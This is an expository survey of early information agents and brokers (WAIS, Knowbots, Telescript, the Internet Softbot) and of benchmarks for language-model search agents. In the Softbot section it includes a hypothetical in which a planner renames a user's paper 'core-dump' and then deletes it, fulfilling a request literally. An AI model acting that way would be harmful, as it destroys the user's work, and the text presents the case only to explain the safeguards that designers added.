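# Information-Gathering Agents and Information Brokers on the Internet: Early Designs and Their Control Problems

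## What information agents and brokers are, and where they came from

An information agent is a program that finds, retrieves and processes information on a network for a person or another program. Some agents go directly to the sources they need, while others depend on a middle-agent, a program that connects those who need information with those who have it. Researchers began to design both kinds of program in the late 1980s, when the internet already held a great deal of useful material but there was no general way to find it. Most of the designs date from the following decade. Agents built on large language models now do the same work for ordinary users and run into many of the difficulties that the early designers faced.

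Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest direct flight from Seattle to Boston on a Friday. The agent first has to work out whether the traveller would accept a more distant airport, or a Thursday flight that saved two hundred dollars. A human travel agent would ask. Next, the agent has to find out who holds the fares, which the request doesn't specify. In *Wide Area Information Server Concepts*, Kahle (1989) counted twenty commercial networks that offered a single reservation service, Eaasy Sabre. The agent then queries each source in the format it accepts, perhaps paying for the answer. The replies arrive in different layouts, and some of them list the same flight twice, so the agent must combine them before it can compare prices.

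The agent then has to choose a flight. It can easily pick the lowest price on its list, but establishing that no cheaper flight is missing is harder. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, point out that travel agents assume they have seen every relevant flight once they have consulted their databases. A program needs to be able to reach the same conclusion about SABRE, the airline reservation system, but not about the whole internet, which nobody can search completely. Finally, the agent reports the flight, or reserves the seat and pays. From this point, a mistake may leave the traveller with the wrong ticket instead of just wasting time.

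### Requesters, providers and the connection problem

Etzioni and Weld take the word "agent" from ordinary life, where it means someone who acts on your behalf, as an insurance agent does. The agent that needs information or a service is the requester, and the agent or source that can supply it is the provider. One program can play both roles, since a server that answers questions may have to query other servers.

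Davis and Smith (1983), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, used the term "connection problem" for the problem of how a requester finds a provider it does not already know. They studied a group of computers working on one large task, and they reasoned from the way human experts share work. When a task is too large for an expert or outside her competence, she looks for help, first splitting the task up if it is too large. If she knows which colleague has the right skill, she asks that colleague directly; otherwise, she describes the task to the whole group. Colleagues who are free and able volunteer, she chooses one, and the two then deal directly with each other. Meanwhile, idle experts look for tasks that suit them, so both sides are searching.

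Davis and Smith assume machines that always cooperate, because somebody has assembled them for a single purpose. On the internet, a fare database belongs to a company with its own purposes. Describing the task to the whole group also works only while the group is small, and Kahle wanted his design to find information "without asking every question of every source". One way to do this is to use a middle-agent, which may be a matchmaker, a broker or a blackboard, depending on who contacts whom. Davis and Smith had already identified the drawbacks of such an arrangement. Any machine with a unique role is a potential bottleneck, and a machine that directs all the others takes the whole system down when it fails.

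Before a requester and a provider can do business, knowledge of the requester's preferences has to be combined with knowledge of the provider's capabilities. Preferences include what the requester wants, what she will pay, how long she will wait and which airlines she refuses to fly. Capabilities include what the provider holds, how to reach it and what it charges. At first, each side knows only its own information. Kahle's design makes the capabilities public in a directory of servers. Each entry gives a description in English, the parent server and related servers, a public encryption key, contact details and the cost. The user's computer keeps a copy of the directory and searches it locally.

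The answers, too, can be filtered at either end. A filter on the user's machine can use knowledge about the user that would be impractical to send out, while a filter at the server reduces the amount of data sent and can suit the particular database. Kahle expected the choice to differ from server to server. The choice also affects privacy, because a middle-agent that does the matching must receive the request, and with it the traveller's plans, whereas the keeper of a public directory need learn little about those who copy it.

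The word "broker" has had several meanings in this literature. Kahle uses it for companies such as CompuServe, which connected paying customers to other firms' databases. In the stricter sense, a broker passes a request to a provider and passes the reply back, so the two sides never communicate directly. A matchmaker returns a list of suitable providers and leaves the requester to contact them. *All Agents Are Not Created Equal* (Huhns and Singh, 1998) uses "broker" for programs that mainly keep a directory of other agents and their abilities, which is closer to matchmaking.

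### Human brokers, online services and the first search tools

Before programs could search for information on a client's behalf, the client could hire a person to do it. Etzioni and Weld say the United States had 1,500 or more information brokerages with human staff in 1995, though they give no source for the count. If it is even roughly right, there was already a market for delegated searching.

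People who preferred to search for themselves could subscribe to an online service. According to Kahle's 1989 notes, CompuServe had about 1,000 services and 500,000 subscribers, who paid by the minute. In France the telephone company offered households a Minitel terminal as an alternative to the printed directory. Kahle objected that these private systems rarely exchanged anything with one another, so a firm with information to sell had to connect to many of them separately. He compared them to railways, which a few owners controlled, and wanted something more like the road system, where a new business could start cheaply.

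His alternative was WAIS (Wide Area Information Servers), a joint project of the computer maker Thinking Machines, Apple and Dow Jones. In the draft of November 1989, the user's workstation was to act as "librarian and information collection agent". The user types a question in English and gets back a ranked list of documents. The simplest scoring method counts the words that a document shares with the question. The user can mark the good items and ask for more like them. She can also save the question in what Kahle calls a Dynamic Folder, which keeps collecting new answers, checking a newspaper every day, for example, and a dictionary only once. To find sources, she searches the directory of servers, which is itself a server and answers the same kind of question.

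This draft already raises many of the problems that later research took up, including those Kahle could not solve. He saw that a server paid by use has an incentive to give all its own documents the top score, and he proposed that the workstation keep its own record of how useful each server had been and lower the scores from servers that overrated their documents. He also recognized that a machine spending its owner's money needs a budget, but he wrote only "We need ideas on this one" about who should enforce the limits and who might override them.

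Archie began as scripts that Alan Emtage wrote in June 1990 to fetch the file listings of public archives, because he was tired of logging on to each site by hand. Outsiders took an interest, and his colleagues added a way for others to run searches. His associate Peter Deutsch tells this story in *Life Before (And After) Archie*. The index covered only file names, so users had to know the approximate name of what they wanted, as Berners-Lee (1992) noted in *Archie*. Gopher offered nested menus instead, and Veronica searched the menu titles. By August 1994, Foster (1994) had catalogued about a dozen such tools, including the World Wide Web, in *Networked Information Retrieval*.

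The connection problem returned with the web under another name. In CERN's *Keeping Track of WWW Servers* (1992), a reader asks how users can learn a server's address and how a server can announce that it exists, and the reply calls this "the resource discovery problem". One answer was programs that collected pages and indexed their words, and several appeared within a short time. An early Netscape page, *Internet Search*, compared some of them by searching each for "surf". WebCrawler found 266 documents, Harvest 166, and the University of Geneva's catalogue a little over 150 summaries. The Geneva count includes words such as "surface", so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that searchers in those years had several indexes to consult, each with its own coverage and matching rules.

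### The case against searching by hand

Etzioni and Weld thought that neither browsing nor indexes would remain adequate for long. People ordinarily used computers by direct manipulation, clicking on objects and dragging them. This works for printing a file but not for searching hundreds of networks, because the user has limited time to inspect a growing number of things. They cited Alan Kay, a pioneer of graphical interfaces, who had argued in 1990 that nobody would want to spend hours on such a search and that background programs that understood the user's goals should do it. They conceded that some people enjoy browsing, and limited their argument to the tedious part of it.

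They make more specific complaints about the indexes. Keywords were an awkward way to ask for a reliable florist in Chicago or the fax number of the White House. An index gave every user the same results regardless of their interests, and the number of false hits appeared to grow quickly with the size of the web. Indexes also missed information, such as airline fares, held in databases that were reachable from the web but were not themselves web pages.

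These arguments were based on experience, not measurements, and some have held up better than others. Search engines came to rank pages far better than the indexes of 1995 did, and people kept searching for themselves for decades. The complaint about databases was sounder, because a better ranking of pages does not query a fare system, compare the replies or book a seat. Travellers still had to do most of that themselves or find a service that had already combined the sources.

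### What counted as an agent in 1995

The word "agent" was in fashion by then, and Etzioni and Weld wrote their survey partly to find out what people meant by it. They collected the qualities that researchers had proposed as desirable:

- An agent is autonomous. It accepts a high-level goal and works out how and where to meet it; it can modify a request, ask for clarification or refuse; it chooses its actions to fit the circumstances, without a script; and it can start work when it senses a change, without a command.
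- It has temporal continuity, which means that it runs all the time, where an ordinary program turns one input into one output and stops.
- It has character, a believable personality and emotional state.
- It is communicative, and can hold complex exchanges with people and other agents to get information or help.
- It is adaptive, adjusting itself to its user's habits and to changes in its surroundings.
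- It is mobile, able to move from one machine to another.

No agent of the time had every quality on the list, and researchers did not agree on which mattered most, so the list does not serve as a definition. The two researchers who drew it up saw little value in giving working software a character, and they predicted that Bob, Microsoft's cartoon-like interface for home computers, would die out. Their prototype, the Internet Softbot, turned a user's goal into a sequence of network commands and did well on autonomy. It did less well on continuity, since it rarely ran for more than a few days without a restart. They saw no reason to make it mobile.

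Their scale is more useful than the list because it orders agents by how much work they take away from the user. The adviser is at the low end. WebWatcher, from Carnegie Mellon University, suggested which link to follow next and learned from the user's reaction. A bad adviser is like a backseat driver. Indexes such as Lycos and WebCrawler are in the middle. They resemble taxi drivers because they take the user to an address, possibly the wrong one, and leave her there. The concierge, the role intended for the Softbot, is at the high end. The user says what she wants and doesn't have to use the network herself.

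Agents higher on the scale save users more effort but show them less of the evidence behind a result. A user who follows WebWatcher's advice sees every page and can judge it, while the concierge may return a single fare without showing which sources it consulted, what it passed over, or why it stopped looking.

### A short chronology

The years up to 1998 are mostly those of the texts that describe the systems, some of which had been running for a while.

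| Year | Systems and texts |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf's plan for Knowbots |
| 1989 | Kahle's draft for WAIS |
| 1990 | Emtage's scripts, the start of archie |
| 1992 | CERN's note on resource discovery |
| 1994 | Internet Softbot; Foster's catalogue, with gopher and Veronica |
| 1995 | Etzioni and Weld's survey, with Lycos, WebCrawler, InfoSeek, WebWatcher, FAQFinder and SIMS |
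| 1998 | InfoSleuth, in Huhns and Singh's column |
| 2025–2026 | Language-model agents that search and use websites for a person, among them OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent |

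## Programs that travel to the data

An agent can stay on the user's machine and send its questions across the network, or it can move to the machine that holds the data and search there. A program that moves to another machine and continues running there is a mobile agent. In *The Digital Library Project*, Kahn and Cerf (1988) proposed an early, ambitious plan for such programs, which they called Knowbots, short for knowledge robots. Kahn and Cerf had designed the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s and were now at the Corporation for National Research Initiatives (CNRI), a non-profit organization in Virginia.

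### A library served by Knowbots

The plan was to join personal, commercial and national collections into one Digital Library System with common standards. Each user would have a Personal Library System on her own workstation, connected to the rest of the system. The first application was fairly modest. It would help a user find a particular document that she could not describe exactly but would recognize.

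Suppose a researcher remembers a report on aircraft wiring but not its title or author. She describes it in ordinary English to an interface Knowbot, which interprets the request and checks that it is valid, a step that Kahn and Cerf admitted was "largely research". The interface Knowbot passes the request to a search and retrieval Knowbot, which draws up a plan and may consult other Knowbots that specialize in search strategy or in the subject. The search Knowbot then creates one or more temporary retrieval Knowbots. If the report is on the researcher's machine, a retrieval Knowbot gets it from the Knowbot that manages local storage. Otherwise, the retrieval Knowbot travels over the internet to another part of the library and gets the report there. The system deletes the retrieval Knowbot once the task is done.

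A retrieval Knowbot has to find where to go, which is the connection problem again. Kahn and Cerf gave this job to a "cartography" Knowbot, which records what the other parts of the library hold. They offered less help with vague requests, and moving the program closer to the data doesn't make such requests clearer. If a user asks for a message about workstation design that arrived six to eight months ago, a Knowbot may have to read all of the user's messages, and several hundred may match.

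Every computer in the library runs part of a shared Knowbot Operating Environment, or KNOE. This software creates, clones, schedules and deletes Knowbots, and moves them between machines using a "teleportation protocol". It also carries messages between Knowbots so that they can work together at a distance, and authenticates those messages when necessary. A registration Knowbot may decide whether a machine should admit an arriving Knowbot. Kahn and Cerf left the protocols and the detailed design of Knowbots to later volumes.

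They paid more attention to copyright. A courier is a trusted Knowbot that accompanies a document, a database or even a single paragraph, and protects the owner's rights. A reader can reach the text only through the courier. If the owner charges for each use, the courier either reports every use or requests permission first and refuses access without it. When a reader copies a passage into her own work, the system creates a new courier for that passage, which represents the owner's possible interest in the new work. Botelho (1989), in *The Electronic Library*, reports a talk in which Cerf described the same idea as a layer of software around every object that checks who is requesting what before it responds. The courier runs on a computer that the reader controls, so it can protect the owner only if that computer executes it faithfully.

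The plan also kept Knowbots within a single library system, so they could not roam the wider internet. Kahn and Cerf expected other, independent systems to appear, and assumed that Knowbots could not pass between them. The systems would instead exchange requests and documents in a common language, probably one close to English. The designers therefore avoided the hardest case, in which a program arrives from a stranger.

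Kahn and Cerf planned five years of work, with six simple Knowbots due in the first two. CNRI had started on interfaces and specifications by October 1989, according to Botelho's notes. The best-documented product is a search tool for the medical databases of the US National Library of Medicine. Calcari's *Knowbots Deliver The Goods* described it in the spring of 1991. Users filled in a form on a workstation and could run several Knowbot queries in parallel while they searched other databases by hand. The program stored their passwords in encrypted form, so they had to enter each one only once. By then, three of the project's four goals were nearly complete, and the team was still investigating the fourth, retrieving non-text material.

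The tool was useful, but it did much less than the 1988 plan had proposed. A single request could not yet search several databases in turn until it found an answer, though Calcari expected this to be possible within months. Knowbots also had little travelling to do. The user's program typically ran on a computer at CNRI and the database server on another at the Library, while the databases were separate systems that the server reached over a network. A Knowbot could apparently go as far as the server, but the server then sent the databases an ordinary remote query.

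### Telescript: places, tickets and permits

General Magic, a Californian company that wrote software for handheld communicators, turned mobile agents into a commercial product. White's *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996) contrasts the company's programming language, Telescript, with remote procedure calling, in which one computer asks another to carry out an operation the second already offers, then waits for the result. If a user wants to delete every file more than two months old, her computer asks the server for a list of files, then sends a separate command to delete each old one. Counting replies, deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, so a hundred files take 202. With what White calls remote programming, her computer sends one message containing a small program, which finds and deletes the old files on the server.

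Telescript treats a network as a collection of places. Each place offers a service, usually through an agent that stays there permanently. For example, a ticket place sells theatre seats, and a directory place lists other places and how to reach them. To travel, an agent executes the instruction "go" with a ticket, which gives the destination and conditions such as a deadline. The interpreter, the program that runs Telescript code, packs up the agent's instructions and its current state, meaning the information it has gathered and the point it has reached. The interpreter at the destination unpacks both and resumes at the next instruction. If the trip fails, the agent stays where it is and must handle the error.

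White's main example is a shopping agent whose owner wants a product for no more than a certain price. The agent goes to a warehouse place, checks the catalogue and waits. The warehouse cuts its prices by 5% on the first of each month and notifies any agents present. A $100 product falls to $95, then $90.25, then about $86, so an agent with a $90 limit waits for three reductions before it goes home to report. The owner's computer can be switched off the whole time.

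An agent left for three months on somebody else's computer could waste a lot of resources, so Telescript gives every agent a permit. The permit states which instructions the agent may use, and can set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes and an allowance for computation. The interpreter blocks forbidden instructions and destroys any agent that exceeds one of these limits. The agent's owner, the place and the region (a group of places under one operator) can each issue a permit, and the strictest limit applies. An agent that creates others must share its own allowance with them. *Info on Telescript*, a mailing-list note from 1994, calls permits crucial because an agent could otherwise clone itself until the machine crashed. The note also mentions that a place might charge for access to a resource in a unit called "Teleclicks".

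If the interpreter destroys an agent, the agent cannot return with its results. White's shopping agent therefore uses a temporary permit to limit itself to 90% of its time and computation, keeping the other 10% for the return trip. If it exceeds this self-imposed limit, it receives only a warning, then stops shopping and leaves.

### What a traveller saves

The best argument for mobile agents in the 1990s was that telephone lines were slow. Suppose a user with a 28.8 kbit/s modem needs a few facts from a 1 MB file. If her computer downloads the whole file and filters it locally, the transfer takes 8,000,000 ÷ 28,800, or about 278 seconds. If it sends a 20 KB agent and gets 5 KB of results back, transferring the 25 KB takes about 7 seconds. The agent reduces traffic whenever its own size plus the size of its results is smaller than the data the user would otherwise download.

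Agents can save a lot of bandwidth when the collection is very large. In *Mobile agent applications*, a set of interviews from 1999, Milojicic spoke to Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø, whose group sent agents of 5 to 6 KB to filter terabytes of satellite images. The group also built a conventional version for comparison, and Johansen reported a "tremendous" saving but gave no figure in the interview.

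However, the modem calculation compares the agent with a rather poor alternative. If the server already offers a suitable search, the user can send a 1 KB query and receive the same 5 KB of results in under 2 seconds, which is faster than using the agent. Mobility saves traffic only where the server holds the data but lacks the procedure that the user needs. White recognized this and regarded customization as the strategic advantage, since users could add functions to a server without waiting for its owner to write them.

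Faster networks also made the saving matter less. At 10 Mbit/s, fetching the whole file takes 0.8 seconds and using the agent takes 0.02. The ratio is still forty to one, but the user saves less than a second, and the server may spend that long starting the agent and interpreting its code. Mobile agents kept their advantage for huge archives and for devices with poor or intermittent connections.

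### Hostile agents and hostile hosts

A visiting agent may try to read private files, damage the machine or use up its capacity. The host can defend itself well because it controls everything the agent does. Telescript's interpreter can refuse an instruction, and the warehouse gives visitors a version of the catalogue they cannot alter. Telescript also checks each agent's "authority", the person or organization it represents, whenever the agent enters a new region. White hoped this would discourage viruses, which depend on anonymity. Proposals for identifiers for present-day agents have a similar aim.

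Majewski (1995), a computer engineer at the University of Virginia, argued on a web developers' mailing list that this problem was no reason to reject mobile agents. People already downloaded programs from the network and rarely read the code before running it, so even without mobile agents they would need languages that could run untrusted code safely. Once such languages existed, the main objection to mobile agents would disappear. He was right about the general need, since web browsers now routinely run code from strangers, but his argument addresses only the danger to the host.

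The agent has no comparable defence against its host. White's shopper carries its owner's limit of $90 in its state. Telescript's rules prevent other agents from reading that number, but the warehouse's operator runs the interpreter that enforces the rules. A dishonest operator could modify the interpreter, read the limit and stop lowering the price once it reached $90. The operator could also save a copy of the agent, test how it responds to one set of prices, then restart from the copy with different prices. The restarted agent would have no record of the earlier trials. *Info on Telescript* says that a place apparently could not hold visiting agents to ransom unless somebody hacked the interpreter, but a hostile host could do that.

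Encryption protects the agent in transit but not after it arrives, because the host has to be able to run the code. Checking the host's authority tells the owner who operates the machine, so she can restrict her agent to operators she trusts, but it doesn't prove that they will run the agent honestly. David Kotz of Dartmouth College, another of Milojicic's interviewees, called protecting agents from malicious hosts the biggest security problem, though he added that it does not arise in many applications. For example, an agent that filters public satellite images carries little secret information.

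Etzioni and Weld raised the related problem of privacy. Their Internet Softbot could already reach remote services from its home machine, and they warned that moving it to other machines might expose the user's goals and preferences. A remote query reveals the route and date to an airline, but it need not reveal that the traveller would pay another two hundred dollars or accept a Thursday flight. A mobile agent could leave those preferences on the user's computer and bring back a list of flights for that computer to choose from, but it could then no longer complete the purchase while the user was offline. The privacy problem is therefore most serious for the shopping and booking agents that General Magic wanted to sell.

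### Why most agents stayed at home

IBM researchers both developed the idea and questioned it. In *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing*, Chess, Grosof and colleagues (1995) proposed agents that would go from server to server until they found one that could help, or had collected information from all of them. Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum (1996) were more critical in *Mobile Agents*, which Chess had circulated in March 1995. They concluded that, with one narrow exception, other methods could do everything that mobile agents could do. They added that hosts would need highly secure environments, that the security would limit what agents could do, and that an agent that only delivered a message would be less efficient than ordinary email. They still favoured mobile agents, because one general framework could support many applications that would otherwise each need their own solution.

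Kotz made much the same case in 1999. He valued mobile agents as a uniform way to solve many problems, and did not think they had a "killer application". This is a reasonable argument for a programmer, but it gave the owner of a server little reason to adopt agents before others did. An agent can visit only machines that run the right interpreter, and Etzioni and Weld noted in 1995 that few sites had one for Telescript. White had promised that users could add functions to a server without a business decision by its owner, but the owner first had to decide to admit agents. Kotz expected that accepting unfamiliar programs would make the system much harder to manage. A remote call required far less of the owner, who could choose which operations to offer and keep everyone else's code off the machine.

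Experience also weakened the case for agents that make several stops. Johansen's group started with these as its standard design, but found that most agents in real applications made a single hop. An agent that goes to one server, filters the data and returns does the work of an elaborate query, which the server's owner can often provide instead. By 1999 Milojicic, who had worked on moving running programs between computers, wrote that the promised deployment had not happened. The interviews record the views of a few specialists and do not measure how much each obstacle contributed, but none of the specialists disputed the lack of adoption.

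Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, reported a discussion among specialists, including Harrison, and recommended that the field turn from mobile agents to mobile code in all its forms. Code did travel widely on the web, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one White had planned, with servers sending scripts to run in the user's browser. The user's machine hosted the code and had its own means of restricting it, and her preferences did not have to leave the machine inside a program. Agents that searched for her could also run there and call remote services through whatever commands those services offered.

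## How an agent turns a request into a search

Oren Etzioni launched the Internet Softbot project at the University of Washington in the autumn of 1991. The Softbot, short for "software robot", stayed on its home machine and reached the network through ordinary commands, such as ftp, which fetches files, and finger, which looks up people. It used some commands to get information about its surroundings and others to change them, much as a physical robot uses cameras and arms.

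Rodney, an early version of the Internet Softbot, did chores on UNIX computers. It could watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle", or compress large files at midnight. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal list library and database searches among the tasks they had not yet implemented. The later Internet Softbot could query remote databases and find a person's email address from a name.

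### The four modules

The user makes a request by filling in a form on the screen, for example to send a colleague all the budget memos that are not drafts, and the program translates the form into a logical formula. Because the formula can contain "all", "some", "or" and "not", the user can ask for things that the underlying services do not offer, such as fetching only the files the user lacks, which ftp cannot do on its own.

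Four modules then handle the request. Etzioni and Weld give the approximate share of the code in each, with the last tenth going to miscellaneous support:

- The task manager (10%) schedules all the important activities, from planning to connecting to a server, and can put a job off until later.
- The XII planner (25%) looks for a set of actions that will achieve the goal. Its name stands for "eXecution and Incomplete Information".
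- The model manager (25%) is a database of everything the Softbot has observed.
- The internet domain models (30%) describe each command and service, hold background facts about people and machines, and include rules that guide the planner's search.

Each description in the domain models states what the Softbot needs to use a service and what the service returns. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, give the example of netfind, a service for finding people's addresses. To use it, the Softbot must know the person's first and last names and either a city or an institution. Netfind then returns a user name and the name of a machine.

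Suppose the user wants the address of David McAllester, a computer scientist, and the Softbot has no record of where he works. The planner makes finding his institution a subgoal. It identifies a bibliographic database that may contain a technical report by McAllester, which would name his institution, and then passes the institution to netfind. The planner does this without a script written to connect the two services. When a new service appears, a programmer describes it and adds some rules about when to try it, and the planner can then combine it with the others.

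### Observing and changing

Rodney's designers divided a command's effects into those that change the world and those that only change what the agent knows. Renaming a file changes the world, while the UNIX command wc counts the words in a file without changing it, so its effects are observations.

A planner that ignores this difference can satisfy a request in a disastrous way. Suppose the user wants to find the file named "core-dump" so that she can delete it. The planner could make sure that some file has that name by renaming her unfinished paper "core-dump". This achieves the goal as written, and the next step deletes the paper.

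Rodney therefore labeled each goal. A "find-out" goal requires the planner to determine whether something is true without changing it, which rules out the renaming. A "satisfy" goal allows any means, and a "hands-off" goal forbids a particular change, such as deleting any file. The team also wanted more general safety constraints on the planner but had not implemented them by 1994.

### Planning when information is missing

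A classical planner starts with a complete description of the world, works out a whole plan and only then acts. No agent can have such a description of the internet. Etzioni and colleagues considered three ways to plan without one:

- The planner can prepare a branch for every contingency. This is hopeless on an unfamiliar machine, where it cannot list the possible directories in advance.
- It can assume the missing facts and plan again if they turn out to be false. This is reasonable for a file's access permissions, but when the task is to locate a file, it makes no sense to assume the location.
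- It can gather information partway through planning and use the results to complete the plan.

The XII planner picks a goal that its plan does not yet meet, and looks for a known fact or an action that would meet it. The preconditions of each new action become further goals. If one step would undo something that another step needs, the planner reorders the steps or adds a goal that prevents the conflict. It can also execute a step before it has planned the rest. If a choice fails, it goes back and tries another.

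The project's standard example is the request "Get all of Kambhampati's technical reports that aren't already stored locally." Kambhampati was another planning researcher. At the start, the Softbot knows neither which machine holds his reports nor how many there are, so it cannot write the commands to fetch them. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs commands to find Kambhampati's host, the machine that holds his reports.
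2. It connects to the host and sees which reports are available. Suppose there are five.
3. It checks which of the five are already on the user's system. Suppose it finds two.
4. It now has three named reports to fetch, and only at this point does it plan the detailed ftp commands.

The words "all" and "aren't" make this request harder than it looks. To fetch all the reports, the Softbot must establish that it has not missed any. To decide that a report is not stored locally, it must establish that it has looked everywhere the report could be. Failing to find something does not usually prove that it is absent.

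### When the agent may conclude that it has seen everything

Many databases and planners make the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from their records as false. A payroll system can do this safely, because somebody who is not on the payroll is not an employee. On the internet, the assumption would lead an agent to conclude that any report it had not seen did not exist. But without any such assumption, the agent could never finish a request for all the reports on a subject, because there might always be another it had not found.

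Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, solved this by letting the agent close the world in one place at a time. Their solution relies on the fact that some commands return exhaustive answers. The UNIX command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. If it lists two files in the directory /tex, the agent learns that those two are there and also that no others are. The agent could not write down every file that is absent, since the list would be infinite, so it makes a single entry in a second database:

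LCW(in(*f*, /tex))

LCW stands for local closed-world information. The entry means that the agent's first database lists every file in /tex. To check whether a file is in /tex, the agent looks in the first database. If it finds nothing there, it looks for an LCW entry that covers the question. If there is one, the answer is "false", and otherwise it is "unknown".

The same reasoning lets the Softbot conclude, after querying SABRE, that it has every fare between two cities. If the user then says she will fly only with United Airlines, the Softbot can answer from its own records, which already include the United flights. A question about a different route would need a new query.

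The Softbot must withdraw its conclusion if it learns that an airline has raised an unspecified fare by an unspecified amount, or that an airline has added a flight. Golden and colleagues call the first case information loss and the second domain growth, and illustrate them with files. If an agent knows the length of every file in a directory, compressing one makes that file's length unknown. Moving a new file into the directory may add a length the agent has never observed, but the agent can restore its complete knowledge by measuring that file. Removing a file does no harm, since the agent still knows the lengths of the rest. A cancelled flight would also do no harm, provided the Softbot learned of it.

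That proviso matters because the planner assumes that its information is correct and that nothing changes without its knowledge, but fares do. The Softbot dealt with this by giving its beliefs expiry times and recovering from errors caused by outdated beliefs. It had no similar protection against mistakes in a domain model. It treated SABRE as exhaustive because its model described SABRE that way. If an airline sold its seats only by telephone, the Softbot would report the cheapest flight in SABRE as the cheapest flight overall, and nothing in its records would reveal the error. The conclusion about Kambhampati's reports has the same weakness if he also kept some on a co-author's machine.

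### What the records save

The agent also uses closed-world records to decide when it can stop searching. Golden and colleagues imagine a user who wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The Softbot asks the airline and finds nothing that cheap. If it knows that the answer covers all the airline's flights, it can report that there is no such fare. Otherwise it has to try the travel agencies, and it may contact the same agency several times because the agency appears in several directories or has several telephone numbers.

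An experiment measured the effect of closed-world records by running the Softbot with and without them on two sets of UNIX file searches and file moves. Each problem had a limit of 100 seconds of processor time.

| Problem set | Closed-world records | Plans examined | Steps executed | Total seconds | Problems unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| 22 problems | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
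| 14 problems | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| 14 problems | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

In the first set, the records cut the number of executed steps by a factor of 13. Nine of its 22 problems had no solution. The records should help most on such problems, because the agent can stop once it has looked everywhere. Without them, it kept running commands that could not give it new information. All 14 problems in the second set had solutions, and the benefit was much smaller. If the total time without the records includes the full 100 seconds for the unfinished problem, the other 13 together took only about 60 seconds. The advantage in that set may therefore come largely from that one problem.

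The Softbot used the same kind of knowledge to decide when to ask the user a question. For example, a user asks it to send some memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University), and the Softbot has a record of only one Mitchell there. It cannot assume there are no others, so it runs a finger command that returns every Mitchell at CMU, and asks the user to choose if there are several. If she had left out the university, the Softbot would have had to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It therefore first estimates how much work such a search would take, and asks her for more detail if it would take too much. Later work on search budgets developed this kind of estimate much further.

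### What the Softbot could not do

In the tests on UNIX files, the Softbot with its closed-world records finished all 36 problems in the time allowed, but these tests did not measure how often it would fail on real internet requests. Its designers acknowledged other limits. It could not work out from the user's recent email which Mitchell she probably meant. It did not accept requests in ordinary English, and it had only limited support for refining a request through dialogue. When a command failed in Rodney, the planner went back to its last choice and tried something else, without checking whether its model of the command was wrong.

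It also depended on structured services, such as stock quotes and parcel tracking, whose answers had a fixed meaning that a programmer could describe. It had no general way to read a page of prose.

The planner became harder to control as the number of possible actions grew. Etzioni and Weld wrote in 1994 that efficiency had not been a problem in practice, though they relied on rules for which options the planner should prefer. But *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* (Shaked and Weld, 2003) describes the Softbot's planners as having had "limited success". The techniques worked in principle, but they did not scale well, and someone had to write search rules for each subject area as well as a description of every service.

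### Searching without a model of each source

Research agents built on language models avoid most of that work. The user makes a request in ordinary English, and the language model writes a query, reads the results and decides what to do next. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents by giving each model only a Bing search tool and a tool for reading web pages. Nobody had to describe individual websites first, and the agents could use pages of prose that the Softbot could not have read.

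However, these agents have no formal statement of what each source covers. A directory listing is exhaustive, but a search engine returns a ranked selection, so a cheaper flight may exist even if a search doesn't find one. Some web pages do contain complete lists, such as a national statistics table with a row for every province. The agent has to recognize from the page itself that the list is complete and remember this throughout a long search. It has no separate database for storing that conclusion and no rule for withdrawing it when something changes.

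Wong and colleagues at ByteDance wrote 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, to test how thorough such agents are. Each task asks the agent to fill in a table from the live web. One asks for the date, city, country and venue of every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. The researchers report a success rate, which counts only perfect tables, and two other scores, which give partial credit for correct rows and correct cells.

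The best system on *WideSearch* (August 2025), a group of agents running OpenAI's o3 model, produced a perfect table in 5.1% of attempts. A single agent running the same model did so in 4.5%. These scores describe 2025 models. Agents averaged only 2.39% on *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which combines wide collection with longer chains of reasoning.

The low success rate makes performance look worse than it is, because a perfect table requires every fact to be right and an English task needs about 940 facts on average. An agent that got each fact right 99.9% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect table in only about 39% of attempts. Ten people who each worked alone on two tasks, with any tools they liked and no time limit, completed only 20% of them perfectly. On individual cells, the o3 group scored 57% and the people 82%, a large but much less dramatic gap.

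The amount of searching is better evidence that agents stop early. In a separate study of 100 of the tasks, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task. The single agents opened between one and six pages, although they also saw extracts in their search results. Wong and colleagues examined the failures and found that agents often gave up after an unsuccessful search or answered with too little data instead of trying another approach. But more searching did not guarantee a better table. One group of agents, running ByteDance's own Doubao model, averaged 52 searches per task, about twice as many as the o3 group, and succeeded half as often.

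### Stopping too early and stopping too late

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness with shorter answers. Its 900 questions cover 17 fields, and many require a full list, such as every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Most questions refer to a fixed date or source so that the answers do not change.

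The main score combines precision, the share of the submitted items that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that the agent submitted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct list has ten items. An agent that stops after eight, all of them correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. An agent that submits all ten along with four wrong ones has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.83. Because F1 does not show which mistake the agent made, the researchers also sort the answers into categories.

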